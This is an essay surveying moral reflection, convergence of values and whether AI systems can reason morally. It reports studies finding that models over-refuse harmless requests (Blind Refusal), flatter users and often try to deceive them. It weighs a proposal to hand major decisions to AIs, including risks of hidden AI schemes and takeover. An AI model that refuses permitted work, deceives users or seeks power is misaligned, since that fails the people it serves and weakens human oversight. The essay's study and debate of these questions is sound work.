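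Ann therefore wants the largest minds possible and Ben wants the smallest. If engineers can build minds of any size from 1 to 1,000,000, each thinks the other's ideal future contains only about a quarter as much pleasure as their own. Ann and Ben would hardly ever disagree about people living today, whose brains are roughly the same size.

Present agreement may therefore be a poor guide to later agreement. People with very different theories of wellbeing all support curing malaria, because good health helps with almost anything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to diverge as they run out of such improvements and start optimising for what they ultimately value. A future designed for maximum bliss might contain minds with hardly any preferences, and would look poor to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences.

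The procedure for reflecting can also vary, for example in which arguments count as persuasive and how far a person is willing to move from her starting views.

How worrying this is depends on how narrow the range of very good futures is. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that it is narrow, so that small disagreements cost most of the achievable value. If engineers could only build minds up to a thousand times larger than the smallest, Ann and Ben would each lose about half instead of three quarters. And if many different futures are nearly as good as the best one, people don't need to agree so precisely. (They might also bargain over their differences, which wouldn't require them to agree about values at all.)

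### Two models of reflection

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way each of them goes, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Similarly, we may agree today only because our moral reflection hasn't gone very far.

To make this more precise, treat a person's values as a point on a map. Two people start at the same point, and each takes *n* steps of length 1 in random directions, independently of the other. The average squared distance of each from the start is *n*. Because the steps are independent, the average squared distance between the two people is the sum, 2*n*, so their typical distance is

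√(2*n*)

which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. On this model, more reflection leads to more disagreement, although the gap grows ever more slowly.

Now suppose that something attracts both of them to the same point. Each step keeps only 0.9 of a person's distance from this attractor and then adds a random movement with an average squared length of 1. If *v* is the average squared distance from the attractor, it settles where

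*v* = 0.81*v* + 1

so *v* = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The average squared distance between the two people is twice that, and their typical distance levels off at √10.5, or about 3.2, however long they go on.

The attractor also makes their starting points matter less and less. If they begin 100 units apart, that gap shrinks to about half a unit after 50 steps. Without an attractor, they would still be about 100 units apart. People from very different cultures will reflect their way to the same values only if something like this attractor exists.

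An attractor could be a moral truth, if realism is correct, or some feature that all human minds share. It could also be a mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn of ideas so contagious that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and then stops inquiring. So the second model predicts agreement, but not whether the agreed values are good. There might also be several attractors, in which case people with similar starting points would reach the same values, but those who began on opposite sides of a boundary would stay permanently divided.

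### What would tell the models apart?

Our record of moral reflection is probably too short to show which model is right. The table gives the typical distance between two people who started with the same values. It also includes a model with a weak attractor, which removes only a thousandth of each person's distance from it at each step.

| Pull towards the attractor at each step | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
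|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 141 |
| 0.1% | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

After 100 steps, you would need to observe a great many pairs of people to tell the weak attractor from no attractor, but after 10,000 steps the difference is obvious. Moral philosophy is a few thousand years old, and few people worked on it for most of that time, so it may be closer to the 100-step stage.

Agreement is also hard to interpret, because people influence one another. Suppose that after every step our two walkers talk and both move to the midpoint between them. They will always agree, but after 10,000 steps they will typically be about 71 units from where they began. A second pair that did the same from the same starting point, but never met the first, would typically end up 100 units away from them. So if everyone in a well-connected civilisation held the same values, we couldn't infer that their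 reflection had been tracking anything. Yudkowsky's proposal would have the same problem, because it models people as growing up together.

Comparing groups that start from different views and reflect separately would be more informative. No one has run such a test over a long enough period. The closest substitute is probably surveys of national values, which measure all kinds of cultural change and not just reflection. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values grew further apart worldwide, especially on tolerance and self-expression, but became more alike within regions. This could be because people mostly copy their neighbours, or because all countries are moving in the same direction and the rich ones are moving faster, in which case the gap could close later.

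A better experiment would give isolated groups the same information and ample time, vary the order in which they heard the arguments, and check whether groups with opposed starting views kept getting closer. Even then, an experiment lasting a few weeks could detect only a fairly strong tendency to converge. Researchers could have AI models reflect for much longer, but models trained on similar text begin with similar values, so agreement between them is less informative.

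### How much disagreement rests on mistakes?

Optimists reply that people disagree less about basic values than they seem to. Two people who both want to prevent suffering and protect vulnerable people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because only one of them expects families to pressure sick relatives. Other disputes come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. If a better-informed and more intelligent civilisation makes fewer such mistakes, many of our disagreements should disappear.

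This is a good reply to anyone who takes present disagreement as proof that reflection can't bring people together. It also fits Fishkin's experiment in Texas, where informed discussion brought Republicans and Democrats closer together.

But correcting mistakes may remove only part of the distance. Suppose two people are 8 units apart on one axis because of mistakes and 6 units apart on another because of their basic values. By Pythagoras's theorem, they are 10 units apart in total. If they correct every mistake, they will still be 6 units apart, and that gap could still grow as they reflect further.

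Nobody knows how large this remainder is. Professional philosophers know many of the same facts and arguments and are quick to spot one another's errors, yet they remain divided on most of the big questions, and their views barely changed between 2009 and 2020. They may still lack the crucial facts and arguments. But their remaining disagreements probably don't rest on simple errors, which they have had every opportunity to correct.

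Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the popular intermediate view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think that our shared human preferences are too vague to fix all the free parameters, and that anything that did bring us to precise agreement would probably work on other kinds of mind too. This seems right about precise agreement, but a common human psychology might well be enough for rougher agreement, such as that torture is terrible.

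### When open-ended reflection is worth wanting

Each person also has to decide how much to trust reflection when she can't predict its outcome. Lukas Gloor distinguishes open-minded reflection, in which she learns as much as possible before forming convictions, from conservative reflection, in which she protects some convictions from the start. Most people fall in between, and Gloor doesn't think any one point on this spectrum is right for everyone.

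The case for an open mind is strongest for someone who doesn't yet understand her options, since she has a lot to learn and little to lose. But Gloor warns that the answers may not become obvious even with perfect information and unlimited time. She would still have to decide which questions to ask, in which order, with whose help, and when to stop. If she never commits to anything, her values may remain partly undefined. Gloor doesn't object to that, provided she understands it and doesn't mind.

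Some people think we should bet on convergence anyway. They argue that if reflection converges, those who defer to it will gain, and if it doesn't, all outcomes are equally good and nobody loses. Gloor thinks the second half of this argument is wrong. Someone already convinced that preventing torture matters more than creating happiness has something to lose. If reflection changed her mind because of the order in which she happened to read some books, she would have given up a cause she cares about for no good reason.

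Moorhouse and MacAskill also recommend acting mostly as if reflection would converge widely, but their reason is that a single person can probably achieve more in that case. If nobody's values converge, the obvious way to get the future you want is to acquire power. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold. She would gain only about a millionth of the value she would get from controlling everything. If values do converge, she shares her aims with a large part of humanity, and they think she could achieve more by making the world slightly more likely to survive or to go well. The numbers are guesses, and the argument assumes that she would endorse the values everyone converged on.

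Gloor suggests that people with a few firm convictions keep those and reflect openly on everything else. For example, someone might be sure that she wants to help others but undecided about whether creating happy people counts as helping. This seems sensible for each person, but it makes full convergence less likely, because different people will protect different convictions. If two people disagree on a question and both refuse to reconsider it, reflection won't bring them closer on that question.

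## Can AI systems do moral reflection well?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom conjectured that human brains are badly suited to philosophy. He concluded that we could leave some of the eternal questions to more competent successors, possibly AIs, and concentrate for now on making sure that we have such successors.

AI could also make reflection abundant. If 10,000 copies of a system each thought ten times as fast as a person, they would do 100,000 years of philosophy every year. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, expects quick progress because philosophy needs few experiments. He adds that people already know things nobody can check directly, such as that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. Evolution gave us this ability as a by-product of selecting for reproduction, so engineers who aimed for it should do better. He thinks there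 is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

A reader who replied on the Forethought website draws the opposite conclusion from the stars. We know that they go on existing because physicists built a detailed model of the universe from a great deal of evidence, and nobody could have reached it by thinking alone. If ethics also advances mainly through experience, extra thinking time will help less. That would fit Hopster's point about the role of previously excluded groups in moral change.

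### Reasoning about a single case

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes experiments that his research group ran in 2025 and 2026. He thinks the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He is most confident about their reasoning on individual cases. He treats this as separate from whether a model's judgements about many cases fit together and whether the model acts on them.

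In the first experiment, models and people wrote moral analyses of twelve short cases. Judges who did not know which answers came from models rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. When the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail, the models did worse relative to people. In a later experiment, models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, first without distractions and then with them. The capable models produced much the same lists both times, while a very small model did far worse with the distractions.

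A model that overlooked the same feature both times would also have passed, so the comparison measures consistency more than insight. Lazar allows that the test may be too easy. He also points out that anyone who condenses a real situation to 500 words has already picked out most of what matters in it. In many of the moral catastrophes of the past, people failed to notice what mattered. If a written case about a pig farm mentions the pigs' distress, the model doesn't have to notice the problem itself. Lazar's group has begun testing models on video instead, using 190 clips that its members labelled by hand, but it has no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

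MoReBench, a test by a different team, also has 1,000 cases. Philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each case and weighted them by importance. The best models scored about 60–70%, but we don't know how that compares with a good human score because no philosophers took the test. If a quarter of the criteria were so vague that graders in effect tossed a coin, even a perfect answer would score only about 88%.

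Lazar and his colleague Menghang Zhu gave models the same instructions for writing criteria that the philosophers had received. With the models' criteria, performance rose as high as 89% under MoReBench's own scoring method. Lazar and Zhu attribute this to clearer writing, because the models' criteria were less often ambiguous. Scores also rose significantly when they removed the ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria. The first rise could instead have happened because a model's criteria and a model's answers leave out the same things, but that wouldn't explain the second.

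Lazar concludes that moral reasoning about written cases is "either solved or solvable". This seems fair for the kinds of cases philosophers already know how to analyse. But a list of criteria can only reward considerations its writer has thought of. Before Parfit, an answer that raised the non-identity problem would have earned no marks for doing so. We can't learn from such a test whether models could make the kind of discovery Parfit hoped for.

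### Judgements that fit together

Reflective equilibrium requires judgements that fit together, as well as good answers to single cases. *Incoherent Values?*, by Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, tests whether models' judgements do this. It uses "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a clearly better outcome than the one before. A ladder might run from saving one person's life to saving a million. Models had to choose between each statement and 30 unrelated alternatives. A model that prefers saving ten people to some alternative 60% of the time should prefer saving a hundred people over that alternative at least as often.

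The researchers used 100 ladders and repeated each choice 20 times, for a total of 420,000 choices per model. Models put the statements within a ladder in the right order about 97% of the time, so they could tell which outcomes were better. Their choices against the unrelated alternatives were less coherent. A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, scored only 10% for coherence. The best assistants scored between 70% and 80%.

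Some of the remaining incoherence could be chance. With 20 trials each, a statement with a true win rate of 60% will score lower than one with a true win rate of 50% about a fifth of the time. Humans might not do very well either. Lazar replies that other people and institutions keep our inconsistencies in check, and that we should ask more of AI than of ourselves.

He also noticed that models were more coherent on subjects close to those that companies train assistants to handle. He suspects that training gives a model a stable character on familiar subjects, but that the model reverts to the incoherence of the base model on unfamiliar ones. His group has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model could have consistent views about lying and theft but no settled view about how many digital minds should exist. Human intuitions have a similar gap because of how they evolved, so models would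 be weakest on the questions where we most need help.

### From judgement to conduct

In *Blind Refusal*, Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, in cases where helping would harm nobody. For comparison, they included requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok hardly distinguished between them either, but it mostly helped. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini did noticeably better, though all the models were too ready to side with the rules.

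Lazar blames the habit of enforcing every rule on how companies train their models and doesn't think the models lack the ability to do better. Whatever its cause, the habit would be a serious flaw in a moral reformer. In the 1850s, US federal law made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, so an assistant with this habit would have refused to help them.

Most of this research tests whether models understand moral reasons. Lazar admits he is betting that better understanding will lead to better conduct, but the ethicists who condemned meat and still ate it give reason to doubt this. Unlike them, an AI has no lifelong taste for meat, and its developers can train its conduct directly. But training can also introduce new temptations, such as telling users what they like to hear. Davidad, who is hopeful about the values of language models, concedes in *Dialogue*, a written debate, that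 in 2026 they still often try to deceive their users.

### Do capable models arrive at the same values?

Davidad nevertheless thinks that at some point between GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), the best models went from merely mirroring human values to understanding what it means to be good. He compares the newer models to a student who has grasped calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. If there is one idea of goodness for capable minds to grasp, models from different companies should move towards the same values as they improve.

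He says that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture this understanding at all, and that a very experienced user can judge a new model in about two hours of conversation. He regained his own confidence by talking to language models, which he accepts will make some people suspicious. His opponent in the debate is suspicious, and replies that models contradict themselves depending on the prompt and that users tend to draw out answers that match their own way of thinking. If so, an optimist who talks to models from several companies could find that they all agree with him and with one another.

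A small amateur experiment tried to measure convergence. The experimenter told five openly available models that they were running a mining colony, and asked whether to use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. Each model answered 20 times. The weakest rejected the plan on moral grounds 10 times, and three others did so 11, 14 and 16 times. The fifth refused to take part every time. The trend is hopeful, but the 30-point difference between 10 and 16 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The experimenter also classified the answers alone, knowing what result he hoped for.

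Shared training could explain such a result without any discovery of moral truth. All of these models learned from human writing, much of which condemns slavery, and companies then trained them to give answers that people find acceptable. A formula for correlated measurements shows how much this matters. If *N* models have errors with a correlation of *r*, their agreement is worth about as much as that of

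*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Asking nine more models would add very little to asking one.

The models in *Blind Refusal* had also learned from similar text, yet they responded very differently to unjust rules. This suggests that a company's training choices can outweigh any tendency towards common values. A fairer test of convergence would train models on different moral traditions, perhaps including a model trained on nothing written after 1700, and then check whether they came to agree after long reflection.

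### The checking problem

A simple program can check each step of a formal mathematical proof, but nobody has a program that does this for moral conclusions. The computer engineer Wei Dai has raised this problem for years, and it affects both how people use AI and how developers train it. Developers can improve a model's mathematics by rewarding proofs that pass the check. To improve its ethics, they have to reward answers that somebody approves of, and people approve of eloquent and flattering arguments as well as sound ones.

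Suppose that 20% of an AI's surprising moral arguments are sound. Human readers accept 70% of the sound ones, but because the AI is persuasive they also accept 50% of the unsound ones. The probability that an argument they have accepted is sound is then

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.26

so their approval has raised it only from 20% to 26%. A proof checker that never makes mistakes would raise it to 100%.

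Researchers have found signs of this weakness in human approval. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

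AI can also persuade people of the truth. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a language model. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. We can call this an improvement because a fact-checker could examine the model's claims. If the conversations had changed people's minds about whether it is good to create happy people, nobody could have checked the result in the same way.

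Relying on approval can also suppress good ideas, a danger Bentham's Bulldog and Fin Moorhouse discuss in a Forethought podcast. If trainers mark down moral conclusions that seem weird, models will learn to avoid them, including any that are true.

### Two plans for training better philosophers

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there are ways around the checking problem, including what he calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the graders' conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, many readers can see that Parfit was a very good philosopher without being able to match him.

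Moorhouse doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough, because small errors would compound. If each generation of graders passed on 95% of what was good in the previous generation's standards, only about 36% would be left after 20 generations. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the ideal Kantian might be exactly as skilled as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for skill would never settle which of them was right.

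The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and give the philosophical questions to whichever AI did best.

Testing AIs on forecasting would probably weed out careless reasoners. But two AIs could forecast equally well while one gave great weight to the suffering of insects and the other gave it none, so the test wouldn't select between moral starting points, which are the main target of Street's argument. Commenters on the Forethought essay raised a similar concern, that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about the rest. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should also test the AIs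 on philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. That would help, but it can only filter out errors we already recognise.

He also considers whether an AI that has never felt pain could understand why pain is bad. He thinks it might learn this from human writing, and that if it can't, we should build conscious AIs to do the reflecting. The second suggestion may trouble people who worry about the welfare of digital minds, since it would mean creating minds that can suffer in order to learn how to treat them.

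### Advisers and mediators

People could use AI for moral reflection without giving it any power. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes two kinds of AI moral adviser that philosophers have proposed. One would monitor a person's body, mental state and surroundings. It could warn her that she was too tired to judge well, or recommend the action that best fitted her stated values. The other would ask her questions, like Socrates, to make her think harder.

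The monitoring adviser mainly helps people apply the values they already have. That could be very useful, since many people fail to live up to their own standards, but such an adviser would only have made a conscientious slave owner more consistent. The Socratic adviser could lead someone to question her values. It also partly avoids the checking problem, because she works through the reasons herself, though the adviser still chooses the questions.

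Erler and Müller warn that a company might quietly program an AI adviser to steer users towards choices that benefit the company. They suggest certifying advisers, perhaps with help from ethicists, and they want advisers to justify every recommendation in detail. Certifiers could catch an adviser that ignored relevant facts or favoured its owner's products, but they would find it harder to certify that its moral conclusions were right. An adviser trained to persuade could also produce convincing justifications for bad advice.

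AI can also help groups deliberate. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,700 participants in total. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a divisive political question. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the most support. The members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

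This is encouraging for anyone who wants people with different values to live together. It is weaker evidence about moral reflection, because the system looks for statements that people will endorse. If a group overlooked the interests of animals, everyone in it could like a statement that overlooked them too.

### The proposal to hand over major decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions themselves, because better advice changes little if people ignore it. He cites people who keep eating meat after concluding that it is wrong. He also expects that most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligence told humanity that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously.

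He sets six conditions that AIs should meet first:

- Alignment: we have strong evidence that they are not hiding any schemes, either from their behaviour when they could misbehave or from research that reveals their motives.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find the moral truth, sometimes hold views that no human holds, and change their minds in response to evidence.
- Openness: they don't fix their present values in place for ever.
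- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are far better than humans at the decisions we give them.
- Testing: they have already done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and have advised humans on larger ones.

Bentham's Bulldog does not think today's models meet the coherence condition, and Lazar's ladders are evidence for his view. The philosophical condition would be harder to verify. He suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks, but both methods rely on human approval.

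His first reason for a handoff is that evolution did not select humans for moral excellence, whereas developers can aim for it in an AI. He also expects AIs to become much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with crises that would overwhelm a human government. He wants the AIs to be reflective because he agrees with Williams about undiscovered wrongs, and preserving present values would preserve those wrongs too.

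He also relies on guesses about how valuable three possible worlds would be. In an optimal world, people and AIs use resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, they follow a fair bargain between reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, which he expects if there is no handoff, they do neither. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. An unguided world would then have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

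If these numbers are right, even a reckless handoff looks attractive, because a 5% chance of an optimal world and a 95% chance of a worthless one would be worth at least five times as much as the certainty of an unguided world. This assumes that no failure is worse than worthless. If one in ten failed handoffs produced a world as bad as the optimal one is good, the expected value would be negative (0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045). People with suffering-focused views would give those failures even more weight. Bentham's Bulldog can reply that his conditions rule out reckless handoffs, and that humans might also create suffering on a vast scale. The case for a handoff therefore depends heavily on how well we can verify that his conditions are met.

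### Objections to a handoff

Some people object that a handoff would take away humanity's right to govern itself. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already let elected representatives decide for us. He adds that nearly all future minds may be digital, so denying digital minds political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than granting those rights would. He also suggests letting humans keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

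The comparison with representatives works only if we can vote them out. Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal process that would let humans reverse an early handoff, but it would work only if a superintelligent government chose to obey it. The argument about numbers assumes that digital minds will be conscious and extremely numerous. If they are, excluding them would be a grave injustice, but it would not follow that they should govern humans. A commenter on the Forethought site observes that people might not notice much difference between rule by a single benevolent AI and a democracy in which 99% of the voters are digital.

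Another commenter worries about power grabs, because companies and governments can rewrite an AI's values in a way that nobody can rewrite a person's. Whoever gained control of the AIs after a handoff would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project to build the AIs, or a rule that AIs from several companies must agree on a plan before governments act on it, with investigators to look for collusion. He adds that AIs controlled by a corporation would not be virtuous, so they would fail his conditions.

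The commenter replies that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait for the handoff and only then seize control of them. This objection deserves a better answer than he gives, because his conditions apply at the handoff and the danger continues afterwards. If the chance of such a seizure were 1% a year, it would reach 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. Requiring several AIs to agree would help less than it seems to if they share training data and blind spots.

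A further objection is that the AIs might reach conclusions we would hate. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will drift over the long run anyway, unless someone locks them in permanently, which he thinks would be worse. He would also tell the AIs to pursue an upgraded compromise between human values if they find no objective moral truth. If they do find one, he thinks we have reason to follow it, just as someone about to drink poison has reason to stop even if she doesn't know it is poison.

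In the poison example, the drinker already wants to live, so the information corrects a mistake about means, as it did for Railton's dehydrated traveller. The example is less helpful than it looks because an alien moral truth would require people to change the things they want for their own sake. Bentham's Bulldog thinks few people believe in moral facts without caring about them, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect most people would not want to follow wherever such reflection led. Reflection might also lead both AIs and humans to conclude that each should look after its own interests and cooperate only with the powerful. Humans who had already given up power would then do badly, even though the AIs had reasoned no worse than we would.

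A more cautious arrangement would keep humans in charge, with AIs as advisers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this as a temporary stage, but says that in the long run it would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. We know Carlsen is better because he wins. We have no comparable record in ethics, so we often couldn't tell whether a human veto had blocked a moral insight or a persuasive mistake. Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to resist the AIs most strongly on the issues where people's own moral errors are worst. That may be true, but people would also strongly resist an AI with bad values.

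Lazar wants a superintelligence's actions to be justifiable to everyone subject to them. He compares it to a state, whose power liberals try to limit, and would rather not build an AI that imposes any single view of the good, even a demanding and benevolent one. Requiring this justification would guard against a confident moral error by the AI. It would also give up some of what Bentham's Bulldog hopes to gain, because a moral truth that strikes most people as bizarre would be hard to justify to them.

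A contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* wants to pause AI development now, partly to work out how philosophical progress happens and how to make AIs better at it. Researchers could also use the time to make AIs that pursue the good less dangerous to humans, which would reduce the conflict between keeping control and improving the future. A pause would let people study how to check ethical arguments before they had to rely on a method for doing so, though it would not itself produce a proof checker for ethics.

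## Do unforeseen discoveries favour good outcomes or bad ones?

A civilisation can only weigh possibilities that someone has thought of, however carefully it reflects and even with AI's help. Much of what matters in the long run may come from discoveries that nobody has thought of yet. The future could turn out well even with mediocre values if those discoveries tend to make things better, but good values may not be enough if they tend to make things worse.

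The usual name for such a surprise is a black swan. Europeans had seen only white swans and assumed that all swans were white, until they reached Australia and found black ones. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Nassim Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that past experience gave no convincing reason to think possible, that has extreme effects, and for which people later invent explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the First World War, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the internet, so a black swan can be welcome, unwelcome or a mixture. The invented explanations also make us overconfident, because someone who thinks the internet was bound to happen will expect to see the next such change coming.

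Tomasik finds it plausible that something totally unexpected will dominate future suffering, perhaps a discovery in physics, neuroscience or even philosophy. For example, he imagines people finding a source of vastly more computing power. He thinks most of them would use it to run many more minds, and that a significant fraction of those minds might suffer terribly. But he says that most sources of immense power can create more happiness as well as more suffering. So unforeseen discoveries could have enormous effects, but it isn't obvious whether they will favour good outcomes or bad ones.

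### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Perhaps we can ignore effects we can't foresee, because each seems as likely to help as to harm, so together they should cancel out. This symmetry argument could mean that the effects really will cancel, or only that they cancel in expectation, as far as anyone can tell in advance.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, argues that the real effects almost certainly won't cancel. If you stop on your way home to help an old woman across the road, you hold up other people for a few seconds and so change which children are born, as the energy policy does in Parfit's non-identity problem. What those children do will matter far more than the help did. The effects add up like the steps of a random walk, so with 10,000 independent effects, each worth one unit for better or worse, the total is typically about 100 units from zero. The chance that it falls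 within 10 units of zero is less than one in ten.

Greaves thinks effects like these cancel in expectation. One of the children might become a tyrant, but you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you help than if you walk on. If you consider a tyrant equally likely either way, that possibility doesn't affect which choice has the better expected consequences.

This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which holds that if we have no more reason to believe one possibility than another, we should give them equal probabilities. The principle can give conflicting probabilities when we can divide up the possibilities in different ways. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all we know is that each cover has a single colour. The probability of red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are red and nine other colours.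 She suggests that in an easy case like this we can arguably tell natural divisions from contrived ones.

For black swans, the natural division is much less clear. We could divide them into good and bad and give each a probability of one half. Or we could divide them by subject, such as energy, weapons, medicine or minds, and then we would have no particular reason to expect half of them to be good.

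The old woman's case also differs from the future as a whole because either of her choices might lead to the tyrant. If we compare a future in which humanity survives with one in which it dies out, nearly all the discoveries happen in the first, so we can't match each one with an equally likely counterpart in the second. To conclude that the surprises add up to nothing, we have to assume directly that the good and bad ones balance.

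*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, argues that if we are completely ignorant about the far future, we should give a 50% probability to its being good on balance and 50% to its being bad, and that its expected value is zero. It relies partly on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could state a future discovery now would already have made it. It adds that political and economic forecasts are little better than guesses beyond about ten years.

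Even if unforeseen discoveries are equally likely to lead to good and bad futures, these cancel out on average only if the good futures are as good as the bad ones are bad. Whether they are depends on one's moral view. Consider two equally likely futures, one with 80 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the other with 10 of happiness and 80 of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, the futures are worth +70 and −70, and the average is zero. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, they are worth −20 and −790, and the average is −405.

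### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Greaves accepts that indifference doesn't work in what she calls complex cases, where we have reasons to expect one choice to have better unforeseen consequences and reasons to expect worse, and we can't tell how to weigh them. Black swans look like a complex case. Most people would rather do good than harm, which is a reason for optimism, but new kinds of minds might be very easy to mistreat. Not knowing how to compare these reasons doesn't make them balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

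Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, groups the possibilities that haven't occurred to us into a "catch-all" hypothesis, which covers every possible world that our other hypotheses leave out. He thinks it is hard to keep treating the catch-all as neutral once we start discovering what is in it.

His example is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. A supporter might learn of a new worry, that dangerous AIs could exploit human sympathy to take over. She now has to decide whether the possibilities she still hasn't thought of are also worse than she assumed, and by how much. To answer, she would need to know how likely people are to think of bad possibilities when they exist, compared with good ones, and nobody has a reliable estimate of this.

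The possibilities we have thought of are also a biased sample. DiGiovanni suggests that people who like to act may think mostly of reasons their plans will work, and that everyone's ideas depend on the conversations and books they happen to come across. People who study future suffering will have a long list of ways it could occur, and enthusiasts for space travel will have a long list of its benefits. Neither list is much evidence of what both groups have missed.

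He concludes that we should often suspend judgement about which action is better for the whole future, which is different from judging the actions equally good. If two actions were exactly equally good, a bonus of one unit to one of them would settle the choice. But if we can say only that the difference between them lies between −20 and +30, the same bonus moves the range to between −19 and +31, and we still can't tell which is better. In an example with numbers he admits are invented, he supposes that research on controlling AI could do anything from lowering the chance of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points to raising it by one. It might raise the chance if, for instance, it made companies complacent.

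Since people have to choose something, following their best guess is reasonable practical advice, but having to choose doesn't make the guess less arbitrary. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that unknown possibilities may overturn our conclusions, but objects to judging actions by the welfare of the whole world and would begin with the reasons for and against each action. This could help someone decide whether to keep a promise, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to settle other planets, because most of the reasons on both sides are about distant consequences.

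DiGiovanni seems right that we can't safely assume unforeseen discoveries favour good and bad outcomes equally. But we may still know something about which they favour, because we understand at least partly how people use new abilities, even ones we can't foresee. Popper's argument implies that we can't describe the physics of the next century, but we can still predict that people with cheaper energy will use more of it.

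### Discoveries that enlarge and discoveries that correct

Some discoveries, such as a new source of energy or computing power, or a cheap way to travel between stars, would let a civilisation do far more of what it already does. Others let people fix problems with what they already do, as anaesthetics let surgeons operate without causing agony.

The same discovery can lead to both good and bad outcomes. Research on vitamin D in the 1920s gave doctors a way to prevent rickets, which had deformed the bones of many children. It also let farmers keep chickens indoors all year, because the birds no longer needed sunlight, which helped make factory farming possible. The researchers can't have expected their work to affect billions of chickens.

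The table shows how much each kind of discovery would change the yearly value of a hypothetical civilisation that produces 80 units of happiness and 10 of suffering each year.

| | Happiness | Suffering | Value at equal weights | Value if suffering counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discovery | 80 | 10 | +70 | −20 |
| Everything grows a thousandfold | 80,000 | 10,000 | +70,000 | −20,000 |
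| People remove 90% of the suffering | 80 | 1 | +79 | +70 |
| Both | 80,000 | 1,000 | +79,000 | +70,000 |

The enlarging discovery makes a good civilisation better or a bad one worse, but never turns one into the other. It also magnifies disagreements about values, so two people whose valuations of the original civilisation differed by 90 units differ by 90,000 about the larger one. At equal weights, the correcting discovery adds only 9 units to the original civilisation, but if suffering counts tenfold, it adds 90 and turns a bad civilisation into a good one.

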